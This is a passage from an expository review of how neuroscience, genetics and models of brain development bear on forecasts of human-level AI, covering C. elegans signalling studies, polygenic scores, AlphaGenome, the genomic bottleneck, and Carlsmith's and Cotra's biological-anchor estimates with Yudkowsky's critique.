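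Randi and colleagues compared the results with a simulation based on the wiring diagram. The simulation used the number of synapses as a measure of a connection's strength, and gene activity to estimate whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs that were predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more, but the overall match was poor. The predictions scored below 0 on R², a common measure of fit on which a perfect prediction scores 1, so they were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair. Randi and colleagues then chose the strengths and signs that best fitted their recordings, without adding any connections, and the match improved but remained poor.

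Some of the missing signals travelled outside synapses. The team repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides and some other chemicals normally. Signals in these worms matched the wiring diagram somewhat better. In 53 pairs of neurons, a signal passed in the ordinary worms but not in the mutants. Activating the neuron RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses, produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would not respond. Those responses were weak or absent in the mutants. Researchers had earlier mapped such connections by inferring them from gene activity, and these recordings showed some of them carrying signals within seconds.

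The engineered worms crawled at no more than a fifth of the normal speed when free to move, so their neurons may not have behaved normally either. Responses also varied from trial to trial, and the simulation depended on assumptions that may be wrong. But many pairs of neurons joined directly by a synapse or gap junction passed no detectable signal, and that part of the mismatch does not depend on the simulation.

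Experiments on touch had already suggested that counting synapses is a poor way to judge a connection's importance. The neurons that detect touch on the worm's tail make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neurons. Only one of those classes is essential for escape, and just two chemical synapses and two gap junctions link it to the touch neurons.

### Missing measurements and missing theory

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of understanding a system such as the brain: what problem it solves, what steps it follows, and how its physical parts carry out those steps. A list of neurotransmitters or synapses belongs to the third level, and the worm's wiring diagram was incomplete even at that level. Jonas and Kording had complete information at the third level and still could not recover the other two.

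Randi and colleagues measured the worm's missing signals and predicted its spontaneous activity better from these recordings than from the wiring. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model that reproduces the activity of neurons involved in crawling forward and backward. Since 2024, models built from fly connectomes have also correctly predicted the roles of some neurons. Wiring diagrams alone may not be enough to understand a nervous system, but they are probably necessary, as *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* stated in 2011.

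A missing theory is harder to plan for, because more data may not produce it. Such a gap need not be permanent, since engineers can explain everything the 6502 chip does. They know what it is for and which ideas went into its design, while neuroscientists have to discover the equivalent for the brain. Jonas and Kording wrote that if the brain is simple enough, someone may guess how it works and confirm the guess by experiment, but that if it is not, this approach may never succeed.

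## Genetic studies of cognition and models of how genes build a brain (2018 to 2026)

Since Myers and Kurzweil argued about the genome in 2010, researchers have found ways to use a person's DNA to predict, very roughly, how long they stayed in school. They have also built AI models that predict from a stretch of DNA how active a gene will be in many kinds of cell. These results test premise 2, the claim that the genome does not explain cognition. Other researchers have asked how such a small genome can produce a working brain, and whether engineers could do something similar.

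### How a genome-wide association study works

The genomes of any two people match at about 99.9 percent of positions. Geneticists call the alternatives at the remaining positions variants, which usually differ by a single letter. A genome-wide association study tests millions of variants for an association with a trait (Visscher 2022, *Genetics of cognitive performance, education and learning*).

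People inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent, so each person has zero, one or two copies of a variant. Researchers calculate how much the trait differs, on average, with each extra copy, after adjusting for factors such as sex, year of birth and broad patterns of ancestry. Testing ten million variants at the usual threshold of 1 in 20 would produce about 500,000 false results. Researchers therefore accept a result only if chance would produce it less than 5 times in 100 million, which is 1 in 20 divided by a million.

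An accepted variant marks a stretch of DNA but may have no effect itself. Children tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so the accepted variant may only lie close to the one that affects the trait.

A polygenic score is a prediction for one person that adds up the estimated effects of many variants:

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here each x is the number of copies the person has of one variant, and each b is the estimated effect of one copy. Researchers judge a score by the share of the trait's variance it predicts. Variance measures how much people differ in the trait.

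### Schooling and test scores

Surveys often record years of schooling, so geneticists can study this in far more people than have taken an intelligence test. *Genetic Overlap between General Cognitive Function and Schizophrenia* describes years of schooling as a useful proxy for general cognitive function, because the genetic influences on the two overlap heavily. The proxy is imperfect because money, health and personality also affect how long people stay in education.

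In a 2018 study of 1.1 million people, Lee and colleagues found 1,271 genetic variants associated with schooling, and their genetic score predicted 11 to 13 percent of the variance in schooling. They also found 225 variants associated with cognitive test results in about 258,000 people. Their best score for cognitive performance predicted 7 to 10 percent of the variance.

Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, nearly tripled the sample. About three-quarters of the people in it were customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe. Their main score predicted 12 to 16 percent of the variance in schooling, depending on the group they tested it on. To compare their results with earlier ones, they rebuilt the scores from each study by a single method:

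| Year of study | People | Variants found | Variance in schooling predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 126,559 | 4 | 2.6% |
| 2016 | 293,723 | 74 | 5.8% |
| 2018 | 1,131,881 | 1,271 | 10.1% |
| 2022 | 3,037,499 | 3,952 | 13.3% |

Each genetic variant has a tiny effect. One extra copy of a typical variant is associated with 1.4 more weeks of schooling. Combined into a score, though, the variants separate groups of people quite well. In one American sample, 7 percent of people in the lowest tenth of scores had a college degree, compared with 71 percent in the highest tenth.

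The score still predicts poorly for any one person, as Okbay and colleagues stressed. If it predicts 16 percent of the variance, using it reduces the typical error in guessing someone's years of schooling by only about 8 percent, because √(1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.92. It predicted even less of the variance in cognitive tests, at 8.7 percent for a verbal test in one sample and 6.1 percent for a test of mental ability in another.

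The score also predicts poorly outside the population used to build it. Everyone in the main study had European ancestry. In two American samples of people with African ancestry, the score predicted only 1.3 and 2.3 percent of the variance in schooling. Part of the drop occurs because populations differ in how common each variant is and in which variants people inherit together. Okbay and colleagues thought differences in environment probably contributed too.

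### Comparing brothers and sisters

A child who inherits genetic variants associated with longer schooling usually has parents who carry them too. Those parents may have stayed in education longer, earned more and bought more books. A polygenic score therefore reflects some effects of the home as well as those of the child's own genes.

Comparing siblings helps to separate the effects of genes from those of the home, because siblings share a home but each inherits a different random half of each parent's DNA. Okbay and colleagues studied about 53,000 people whose siblings had given DNA and 3,500 whose parents had. After they adjusted for the parents' genetic scores, the effect of a person's own score on schooling fell to 56 percent of its original size. The variance a score explains depends on the square of its effect, so only about 31 percent (0.556²) of the score's predictive power came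 from the person's own genes.

The effect of a separate score for cognitive performance fell less, to 82 percent of the original, which leaves 68 percent of its predictive power. For height, the corresponding figures were 91 and 83 percent. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction*, a study of British twins, found a much larger drop for intelligence. The effect of a score on IQ was 48 percent smaller within families than between them, while the effect on height was about 12 percent smaller. Geneticists therefore do not agree on how much of the link between these scores and cognitive ability comes from the family, though in both studies the drop was larger for intelligence than for height.

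### Heritability from whole genomes

Heritability is the share of a trait's variance, in a particular population, that genetic differences account for. Polygenic scores usually account for a much smaller share. A study of 5.4 million people found 12,111 common variants that account for about 40 percent of the variance in height, but geneticists put the total heritability at about 80 percent, according to *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*. Geneticists call such gaps "missing heritability", and one suspected cause was rare variants, which earlier studies had mostly not measured.

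Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, estimated heritability from the complete genome sequences of 347,630 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They included 40 million variants, some so rare that only about one chromosome in 10,000 carries them. They measured whether unrelated people who shared slightly more DNA were also slightly more alike, a method that does not require knowing which variants matter. They then compared the result with an estimate from relatives in the same study.

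Across 34 traits, heritability estimates from DNA sequences averaged 88 percent of the estimates from relatives. For schooling, the estimates were 35 percent from sequences and 41 percent from relatives. For a short reasoning test, they were 33 and 41 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Rare variants accounted for about 43 percent of the sequence-based estimate for schooling, the largest share for any of the traits.

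Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* reported that both camps in the debate over missing heritability accepted these results but disagreed about what they showed. Those who think genes matter a great deal can point out that the sequence data recovered most of the heritability researchers had expected from studies of relatives, while sceptics can reply that 33 percent is far below the 50 percent or more that twin studies have often reported for adult intelligence. Both figures depend on the population studied and its surroundings. Schooling and reasoning scores were also unusually sensitive to where in Britain people came from, so Wainschtein and colleagues had to correct for geography to avoid inflated estimates.

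### Why differences between people do not explain thinking

Even a perfect polygenic score would not explain how people think, because association studies detect only the effects of DNA that varies from person to person, and most of what makes thought possible is common to nearly everyone. For instance, genes give people two legs, but the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero, because most people with fewer than two lost one through injury or illness. Similarly, a gene that every human needs to learn a language will not appear in an association study unless some people carry a different version.

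The associations also don't show how a variant produces its effect. In the 1970s the sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that refused to send red-haired children to school. Genes for red hair would then lower reading scores, and comparing siblings would confirm the effect was real, but researchers would learn nothing about reading by studying those genes. Actual genetic effects may also be indirect, acting through eyesight, health or the way teachers treat a child.

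Geneticists can get some clues by checking where the genes near their variants are active. Okbay and colleagues found a stronger link with genes active in neurons than with those active in glia, the brain's supporting cells. This narrows the search but doesn't come close to explaining how someone solves an equation.

Okbay and colleagues looked for variants for which two copies have an effect other than twice that of one, and found none among 2.6 million people. A score that simply adds up the variants' effects worked well. This result is compatible with the claim that a gene's effect depends on its context, because each figure in the sum is an average over a great many people whose cells and lives differ. That average can be stable even if the variant does different things in different tissues, so the score can predict without describing any of those processes.

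Weak scores don't show that genes have little to do with the brain, because the scores measure only how well geneticists can predict differences between individuals. Genes wire worms almost identically, so there would be hardly any differences among them to predict.

### Predicting gene regulation from sequence

Variants outside the protein-coding parts of the genome accounted for about 83 percent of the heritability that Wainschtein and colleagues found in the sequences, on average across the 34 traits. Many of these variants probably act by changing gene regulation, so a method for predicting regulation from DNA would help explain them.

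Google DeepMind built AlphaGenome to predict how genetic variants affect gene regulation. Avsec and Latysheva announced it in *AlphaGenome* (June 2025), and the full paper, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, followed in January 2026. The model takes a stretch of DNA a million base pairs long and predicts thousands of measurements that biologists would otherwise make in the laboratory, some of them for every base pair. These measurements include how actively cells copy each gene into RNA, where cells cut and join that RNA, and which stretches of DNA are open to the proteins that control copying. To predict a variant's effect, a researcher runs the model on the sequence with and without the variant and compares the results.

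The model produces 5,930 predictions for human DNA and 1,128 for mouse DNA, according to Nature Asia (2026), and it equalled or beat the best existing models on 25 of 26 tests of variant effects. This is progress on the problem Myers described in 2010, that biologists could not calculate from a sequence what its products would do.

Kosiorek, in *AlphaGenome*, notes that the training sequences came from one standard human genome and one standard mouse genome. The model learns by comparing parts of a genome with one another, and it learns from laboratory measurements what each part does in particular tissues and cells, so biologists have already supplied much of the context. The enhancer that controls *Sonic hedgehog* in the limbs is about a million base pairs from its gene, which is at the limit of what the model can take in at once. AlphaGenome predicts molecular effects, such as a cell making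 more of some RNA, but not how those effects will change a circuit or a thought.

### Changing two genes at once

A harder test is to predict how a whole cell will respond to changes in its genes. Biologists can switch a gene on or off and measure the activity of all the others, but there are far too many combinations to try. Several groups have trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict the untried ones.

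Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested seven such models in 2025. In one data set, experimenters had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes together. The researchers trained the models on the single changes and half the pairs, then had them predict the effects of the other half. All seven models made larger errors than a deliberately simple method that added the separate effects of the two genes in each pair. The models were also no better at finding pairs whose joint effect differed from this sum than a second simple method, which assumed that the changes had no effect on the cells.

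Csendes and colleagues also reported in 2025 that two prominent models did worse than predicting the average result of the experiments in the training data. Other researchers have since argued that common ways of scoring these tests favour an average prediction, and that the models do better on more suitable measures. The models failed on the kind of question that premise 2 concerns, which is how the effect of one gene depends on what else is happening in the cell. The results do not show that cells are unpredictable.

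### The genomic bottleneck

All this work is an attempt to predict the effects of existing genomes. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, was more interested in what a genome has to contain. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), he argued that animals rely much less on learning than AI researchers assumed. A spider can spin a web soon after it hatches. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the examples of mice that react to a looming shape and newly hatched turtles that head for the sea. Much of this ability must come from wiring that the genome specifies in some way.

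The genome is far too small to list the wiring of a mammal's brain, so it must contain rules for producing the wiring. Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and suggested that it might be useful, because a genome with no room for details has to keep the patterns that work in many situations.

Zador and three colleagues tested the idea on artificial neural networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). These networks consist of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Training normally starts with random weights and adjusts them until the network performs its task. The team asked whether a much smaller network could generate good weights for a larger one before it was trained.

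They gave every unit in the large network a label of ones and zeros, similar to the molecular tags that help real neurons find their partners. The small network, which they called the genomic network, takes the labels of two units and returns the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole large network. For images, the labels of neighbouring pixels differ by only one digit, so the small network can easily learn a rule that applies to a whole area of the picture.

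Training alternated between the two:

1. The large network practised its task briefly, which changed its weights.
2. The small network learned to reproduce the new weights as closely as it could.
3. The small network generated a fresh set of weights, and the large network started again from these.

In the simplest experiment, the large network had to recognise handwritten digits. It had 636,010 adjustable numbers, and the researchers repeated the cycle 500 times. They then tested the networks that the small one generated, before any further practice:

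| Task | Compression | Correct without further training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights gets about 10 percent right on either task. When the researchers shuffled the weights generated for the digit task, the score fell to about 10 percent, so the arrangement of the weights mattered as well as their sizes. On the video game *BeamRider*, performance stayed close to that of a trained network even at about 3,500-fold compression.

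A simulated cheetah trained in the ordinary way often learned odd ways to move, such as sliding along on its back. A cheetah controlled by a compressed network ran normally from the start and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%, though this network was compressed only about fivefold.

Other results were less encouraging. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. A network generated for photographs did help with house numbers, and worked as well as copying all the original weights. But in the photograph task, the generated network started from a higher level than an ordinary one and learned no faster. If the human genome mainly provides an unusual ability to learn, this experiment has not reproduced that ability.

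The experiment shows that a short description can produce a network that works immediately. It is weaker evidence about brains, because artificial networks often contain much more than they need, and engineers can commonly remove 90 percent of their weights with little loss in performance. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that the cortex would need at least 100,000-fold compression. They point out that the smallest possible genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. However, a rule short enough to fit in the genome can still produce a useless brain.

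The small network also had an advantage that evolution lacks, because it learned directly from the weights that the large network had acquired by practice. This is as if parents could pass on their synapses to their children, whereas evolution can only favour the animals that do well. The researchers acknowledged this difference and chose their method because it was faster.

Zador did not think his idea brought human-level AI close. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Why AI needs a genome*, he said "we're pretty far from the singularity" and argued that AI lacked the innate abilities that animals have evolved. The article dates from the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and cites GPT-3's mistaken claim that a mixture of fruit juices was deadly as an example of this lack. Language models have since become much more capable without anything like a genome.

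An animal cannot pass its synapses to its offspring, so everything it passes on through its DNA must fit in a small space. Engineers might not need this bottleneck, because they can save every weight of a trained network and start the next one from there. They could still choose to impose it, since it may help a network learn general rules.

### Hiesinger and the need for growth

Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist in Berlin, drew a more pessimistic lesson from the genome's small size. In *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021), he argued that the genome contains information for growing a brain but no description of the finished one, even in compressed form. The brain's details arise only as it grows, which takes time and energy.

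He illustrated this with Rule 110, a very simple program that acts on a row of ones and zeros. To make the next row, the program looks at each digit together with its left and right neighbours and replaces it as follows:

| Left neighbour, digit, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New digit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Eight digits specify all of Rule 110, but its rows soon form intricate patterns, and mathematicians have proved that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. Nobody knows a general way to find the millionth row without computing the earlier ones. Hiesinger compares a genome to the rule and a brain to a much later row. In his view, studying the genome more closely would not reveal the brain, because the only way to get from genome to brain is through growth.

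If he is right, nobody will derive a human brain from DNA by a quick calculation, and engineers who want a machine with humanlike intelligence may have to put it through a long process of growth and learning. This makes the understanding route look longer, at least for anyone who hoped to start from the genome. It matters less to the copying route, which starts from a finished brain.

How far the argument applies to the engineering route depends on what counts as a shortcut. Some simple rules have shortcuts. Rule 90 also produces an intricate pattern, but if the first row contains a single 1, a formula gives any digit in the millionth row without computing the rows in between. It is an open question whether brain development is more like Rule 110 or Rule 90, and the answer might differ between parts of the brain.

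AlphaFold 2 shows that the result of a complicated physical process can sometimes be predicted without simulating each step. The program predicts the final shape of many proteins without modeling how they fold. Training on well over 100,000 known structures made this possible. There is no comparable collection of brains, so a similar shortcut from genome to brain is not in sight.

Even if there is no shortcut to a human brain, there may be another way to reach its abilities, because Hiesinger's argument does not show that every system with those abilities must develop as a brain does. Training an artificial network also takes time and energy, and engineers often cannot tell what it will be able to do until they have trained it. They can therefore accept much of what he wrote about information and still expect to succeed without imitating growth. A machine can also go through its training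 faster than a child develops, so "no shortcuts" does not imply a wait of decades.

### The genome as a generative model

In *The Genomic Code* (2024), Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist in Dublin, and Nick Cheney, a computer scientist in Vermont, start from much the same biology and cite Hiesinger's book. They reject the idea that the genome is a blueprint, because parts of the genome do not correspond to parts of the body. They also find "program" misleading, because it suggests explicit instructions carried out in order. They consider "recipe" closer, because a cook can rely on chemistry without writing it down, but too vague to build a theory on.

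Their own comparison is with an autoencoder, a type of artificial neural network. Suppose one is trained on pictures of horses. Its first half, the encoder, compresses each picture through a layer with few units, and its second half, the decoder, reconstructs the picture from what remains. Because the narrow layer cannot hold every detail, training pushes the network to capture what horses have in common. Engineers call the numbers in this layer latent variables. In a variational autoencoder, each is a range of likely values instead of a fixed one, and the decoder can turn newly drawn values into a horse that was not in the training pictures. A system that can produce new examples like this is called a generative model.

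In the comparison, evolution is the encoder, DNA holds the latent variables and the developing embryo is the decoder. The genome sets conditions that make cells likely to develop in certain ways, rather than describing an animal directly, and physics and chemistry drive much of the development. Chance events in the embryo make each animal slightly different, just as random draws vary the output of the artificial network.

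This also helps to explain the results of the association studies. Farmers can breed cows for milk without disturbing all their other traits, even though thousands of variants may affect each trait and each variant may affect many traits. Generative models of faces have a similar structure. Many numbers affect every feature, but engineers can find combinations that change only a person's apparent age or add a pair of glasses. Mitchell and Cheney suggest that genomes evolved comparable combinations because environments changed in ways that made it useful to alter traits separately.

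Mitchell and Cheney name several limits to the comparison between genomes and autoencoders. An ordinary decoder is ready before it receives its input, but an embryo has to build its decoder as it develops, and each new type of cell reads the same DNA differently. Autoencoders usually learn by measuring their errors and adjusting each weight to reduce them, while evolution works through variation and selection. Mitchell and Cheney do not know exactly which physical features of the genome correspond to the latent variables, or how evolution assigns credit among those variables for a success. They also note that biologists have often been too quick to explain life in terms of the latest technology.

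Mitchell and Cheney agree with Hiesinger that the genome contains no finished brain and that development has to run before there is one. They differ mainly in what they encourage people to try. Hiesinger's emphasis on growth suggests that engineers have left out something essential. Mitchell and Cheney note that engineers may have independently arrived at methods that abstractly resemble evolution's, and they propose using such methods to learn how an artificial genome should build an artificial organism.

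Their account makes human-level AI look somewhat nearer, because it weakens premise 1. If evolution is a form of learning, then a learning process has already produced human cognition without the knowledge of cognition that premise 1 requires. Engineers who train networks by trial and correction may be able to do the same. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals, and the genome may preserve lessons that would be very hard to relearn. Mitchell and Cheney wrote about the form of organisms, and did not estimate how much of evolution's learning an AI developer would have to repeat.

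## How AI forecasts use biology (2020 to 2026)

Mitchell and Cheney did not estimate how much of evolution's learning an AI developer would have to repeat, but Ajeya Cotra had tried to four years earlier. She and Joseph Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. They used a few biological quantities, such as the number of synapses and the length of the genome, to estimate how much computation a machine as capable as the brain might need, without trying to explain how the brain thinks. Cotra then used the estimates to forecast when such a machine might be built.

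### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked what speed a computer would need to perform any cognitive task a person can, given the right software. He measured speed in FLOP/s, the number of additions, multiplications and similar operations a computer does each second.

The method he trusted most counts the signals that cross synapses:

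- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a signal crosses each one about 0.1 to 2 times a second. That makes roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second.
- If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to model each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in all.

He also checked this range by taking a program that does the work of a small part of the brain, such as the retina, and scaling it up. Another check used the brain's energy supply, which limits how much computing the brain can do because physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.

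Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ was less than 10 percent. In 2020 a $10,000 chip could do about 10¹⁴, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku about 4 × 10¹⁷. He stressed that this did not mean human-level AI was close, because someone still had to create the software, which might be very hard.

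After consulting more than 30 experts, he wrote that scientists' understanding of how the brain processes information was extremely limited. For instance, they could not record from all of a neuron's synapses at once, and nobody had built a simulated *C. elegans* that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. He also noticed that the experts' answers depended on where they placed the burden of proof. Some started with a simple model of the neuron and wanted evidence that it left out something important, while others assumed that all the chemistry mattered until someone showed otherwise.

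Carlsmith responded by distinguishing doing neuroscience from forecasting what it will find. A neuroscientist may be right to keep every detail until an experiment rules it out, but a forecaster has to assign some probability now. He therefore widened his range of estimates to reflect his uncertainty. It spans a factor of 10,000, not counting the small chance of much higher figures. His numbers are still rough. He had trained as a philosopher, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

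### Cotra's biological anchors

A computer fast enough to run a program may be far too slow to train it, because training means running the program an enormous number of times. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore estimated the computation needed for training. Her target was transformative AI, which Open Philanthropy defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method had three parts:

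1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.
2. Estimate how quickly better methods would reduce that number.
3. Estimate how many operations a developer could afford each year, and find the year in which the two figures meet.

Biology came into the first part only. Cotra used six comparisons with nature, which she called anchors.

**The lifetime anchor** is the computation a brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, it comes to 10²⁴ operations. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because AI systems learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3, for example, had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. She then raised the figure again, to about 10²⁸, because companies could already afford the lowest amounts of computation and would probably have built transformative AI if those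 were enough.

**The evolution anchor** is the computation done by all the nervous systems in our ancestry. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, and that each had a nervous system like a small worm's, doing about 10,000 operations a second. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that makes 10⁴¹ operations.

**The genome anchor** starts from the 750 million bytes in one copy of the human genome. Cotra suggested that a system might need only that many parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A genome's evolutionary success depends on how an animal's whole life turns out, so she assumed that each piece of training experience would last between one and 32 years, as experienced by the system. She estimated that training would take about 3 × 10³³ operations in total.

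The other three anchors assume an artificial neural network that does about ten times as much computation per second as Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. They differ in horizon length, which Epoch AI defines as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. For example, it takes seconds to spot a mistake in grammar but may take years to find out that a business plan is bad.

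The table gives Cotra's median for each anchor and the probability she assigned to it. The last two columns are a simplified calculation of the date. They start from the roughly 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and assume that "effective computation", which counts both bigger computers and better methods, grows by the same factor every year:

years after 2020 = log(operations needed ÷ 10²³) ÷ log(yearly growth)

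| Anchor | Operations needed | Cotra's probability | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 2039 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

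Cotra's own dates were later than those in the 3.6-fold column because she expected growth in spending to slow. She also gave a 10 percent chance that even the evolution anchor was too low, and assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her report gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

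The evolution anchor is ten trillion times as much computation as the lifetime anchor, but if computation grows 3.6-fold a year, the two are reached only 23 years apart. With exponential growth like this, even huge uncertainty about biology shifts the forecast by a few decades at most. This assumes that the growth continues and that training can find the right software once there is enough computation.

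### Where Cotra's report needed an understanding of the brain

Cotra thought that researchers could build ordinary neural networks without understanding much about how the brain works, because training sets most of the details. If that is correct, premise 1 is false for these networks.

The genome anchor required a different kind of system. An ordinary network has a huge number of parameters and uses each one a few times a second, whereas a system with only 750 million would have to use each one millions of times a second. Cotra doubted that anyone could design such a system soon. Researchers would have to learn how the genome directs the growth of a brain and imitate it, or invent something equally good without that knowledge. The argument from genomics is strongest here, and it counts against Kurzweil's hope of exploiting the genome's small size.

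She also cited mice as evidence against the anchor, since their genome is about as long as ours. If genome length determined the cost of training, a system that learned new video games as well as a person would have cost about $2 million to train in 2020, but nobody had trained one. She still gave the anchor 10 percent weight, mainly because the genome's length might indicate how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long-term tasks.

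### What happened to the 2052 date

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review by Astral Codex Ten. The review found that she had predicted the growth in AI spending quite well but had badly underestimated improvements in training methods. She expected these to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but Epoch AI later put the rate at about 200 percent. Together with smaller errors, this led her to predict that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, it gave a date of 2030.

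She based her estimate of improvements in training methods mainly on one study of image recognition, and she had said she spent less time on the estimate than on any other part of the model. So the largest known error was about the pace of engineering, not the brain.

A mistake about the brain would have mattered less. Suppose matching a brain takes 1,000 times as much computation as Carlsmith thought likely. In Cotra's neural network anchors, a larger network also needs more training data, so training would take about a million times as much computation. That would delay the date by about 11 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about six years at 10.7-fold. Such delays matter to a forecast, but they are much shorter than the century or more that Torsten Wiesel expected it would take to understand the brain.

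### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Much of the essay is an imaginary dialogue, which opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power and projected human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected computers to match it.

Yudkowsky objected that a brain and an engineered system use resources differently, so we can't infer how much one needs from how much the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The computation required depends on how much the designers know, and may be far less than a brain uses if they have a good enough idea, or far more if they don't. He thought nobody could work out the figure until someone had built such a system.

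He also thought Cotra's dates were too late. If existing methods were not going to succeed until the 2050s, people would keep looking for better ones and would probably find one before then.

Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, replied that the anchors were more useful for setting limits on the date than for identifying it. On his blog, Cold Takes, he wrote that developers would probably be able to afford even some of the most extreme amounts of computing power in the report this century. If training on that scale would work, a new method could only make the date earlier. This argument doesn't require Cotra's estimate to describe how people will build the system.

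But the evolution anchor is less secure as an upper limit than it looks, because it counts only the computation inside animals' nervous systems. Anyone trying to repeat evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environments, including food, weather and predators. And if ignorance of how to build AI can multiply the computation needed without limit, as Yudkowsky suggested, no estimate based on nature is certain to be high enough.

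Events so far support parts of both positions. The 2026 review by Astral Codex Ten noted that no revolutionary new method had appeared and that progress had followed measurable trends in computation, much as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late, but this was because existing methods improved quickly. His more basic objection still stands, since a forecast can be close for the wrong reasons, and the review allowed that the choice of anchors may have been lucky.

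The objection also applies to the argument that human-level AI is far off because the brain is so complicated. If we cannot infer what an engineered system needs from how the brain works, the many proteins in a synapse are no better a guide to when human-level AI will arrive than the number of synapses is.

### How much the biological routes contribute

A calculation with invented numbers can show how much a forecast should change if neuroscience turns out to be slow. Suppose that the understanding route and the copying route each have a 5 percent chance of producing human-level AI by some particular year. Suppose also that the three routes are independent, so that success or failure on one does not affect the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

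1 − (1 − understanding) × (1 − copying) × (1 − engineering)

If the engineering route has a 10 percent chance, the combined chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 19 percent, and it rises to about 64 percent if the engineering route has a 60 percent chance.

| | Engineering at 10% | Engineering at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| All three routes | 19% | 64% |
| Engineering route only | 10% | 60% |
| Loss from removing both biological routes | 9 points | 4 points |

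Giving up on brain science removes nearly half of the total for someone who doubts the engineering route, but hardly changes the forecast of someone who expects engineering to succeed. Two people can therefore agree about how slowly neuroscience is advancing and still disagree about how much that matters.

This all assumes that the routes are independent, which premise 1 denies. Suppose engineers cannot succeed until scientists understand how the brain produces cognition, and the chance of that by the chosen year is 5 percent. The engineering route then adds nothing to the understanding route, however promising the engineering looked. The total is at most about 10 percent, because without that understanding only copying could succeed, with a 5 percent chance. If copying needs the same understanding, it adds nothing either, and the argument from biology applies in full again.

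Most people will be unsure about premise 1 and can combine the two cases. Someone who gives it a 20 percent chance of being true, and accepts the 60 percent figure for engineering, should arrive at about 53 percent (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 64). If they give it a 50 percent chance, the result falls to about 37 percent. Brain science might also speed up engineering without being necessary to it, in which case slow neuroscience would lower the 60 percent figure somewhat.

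### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters now rely mostly on measurements of AI systems and the judgement of panels, and their dates range from 2027 to the middle of the century or later. The dates differ partly because forecasters are predicting different targets.

The shortest of the detailed forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group that became known for a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*. It forecasts several milestones:

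- **Automated coder:** an AI that the leading AI company would find harder to give up than its human programmers.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
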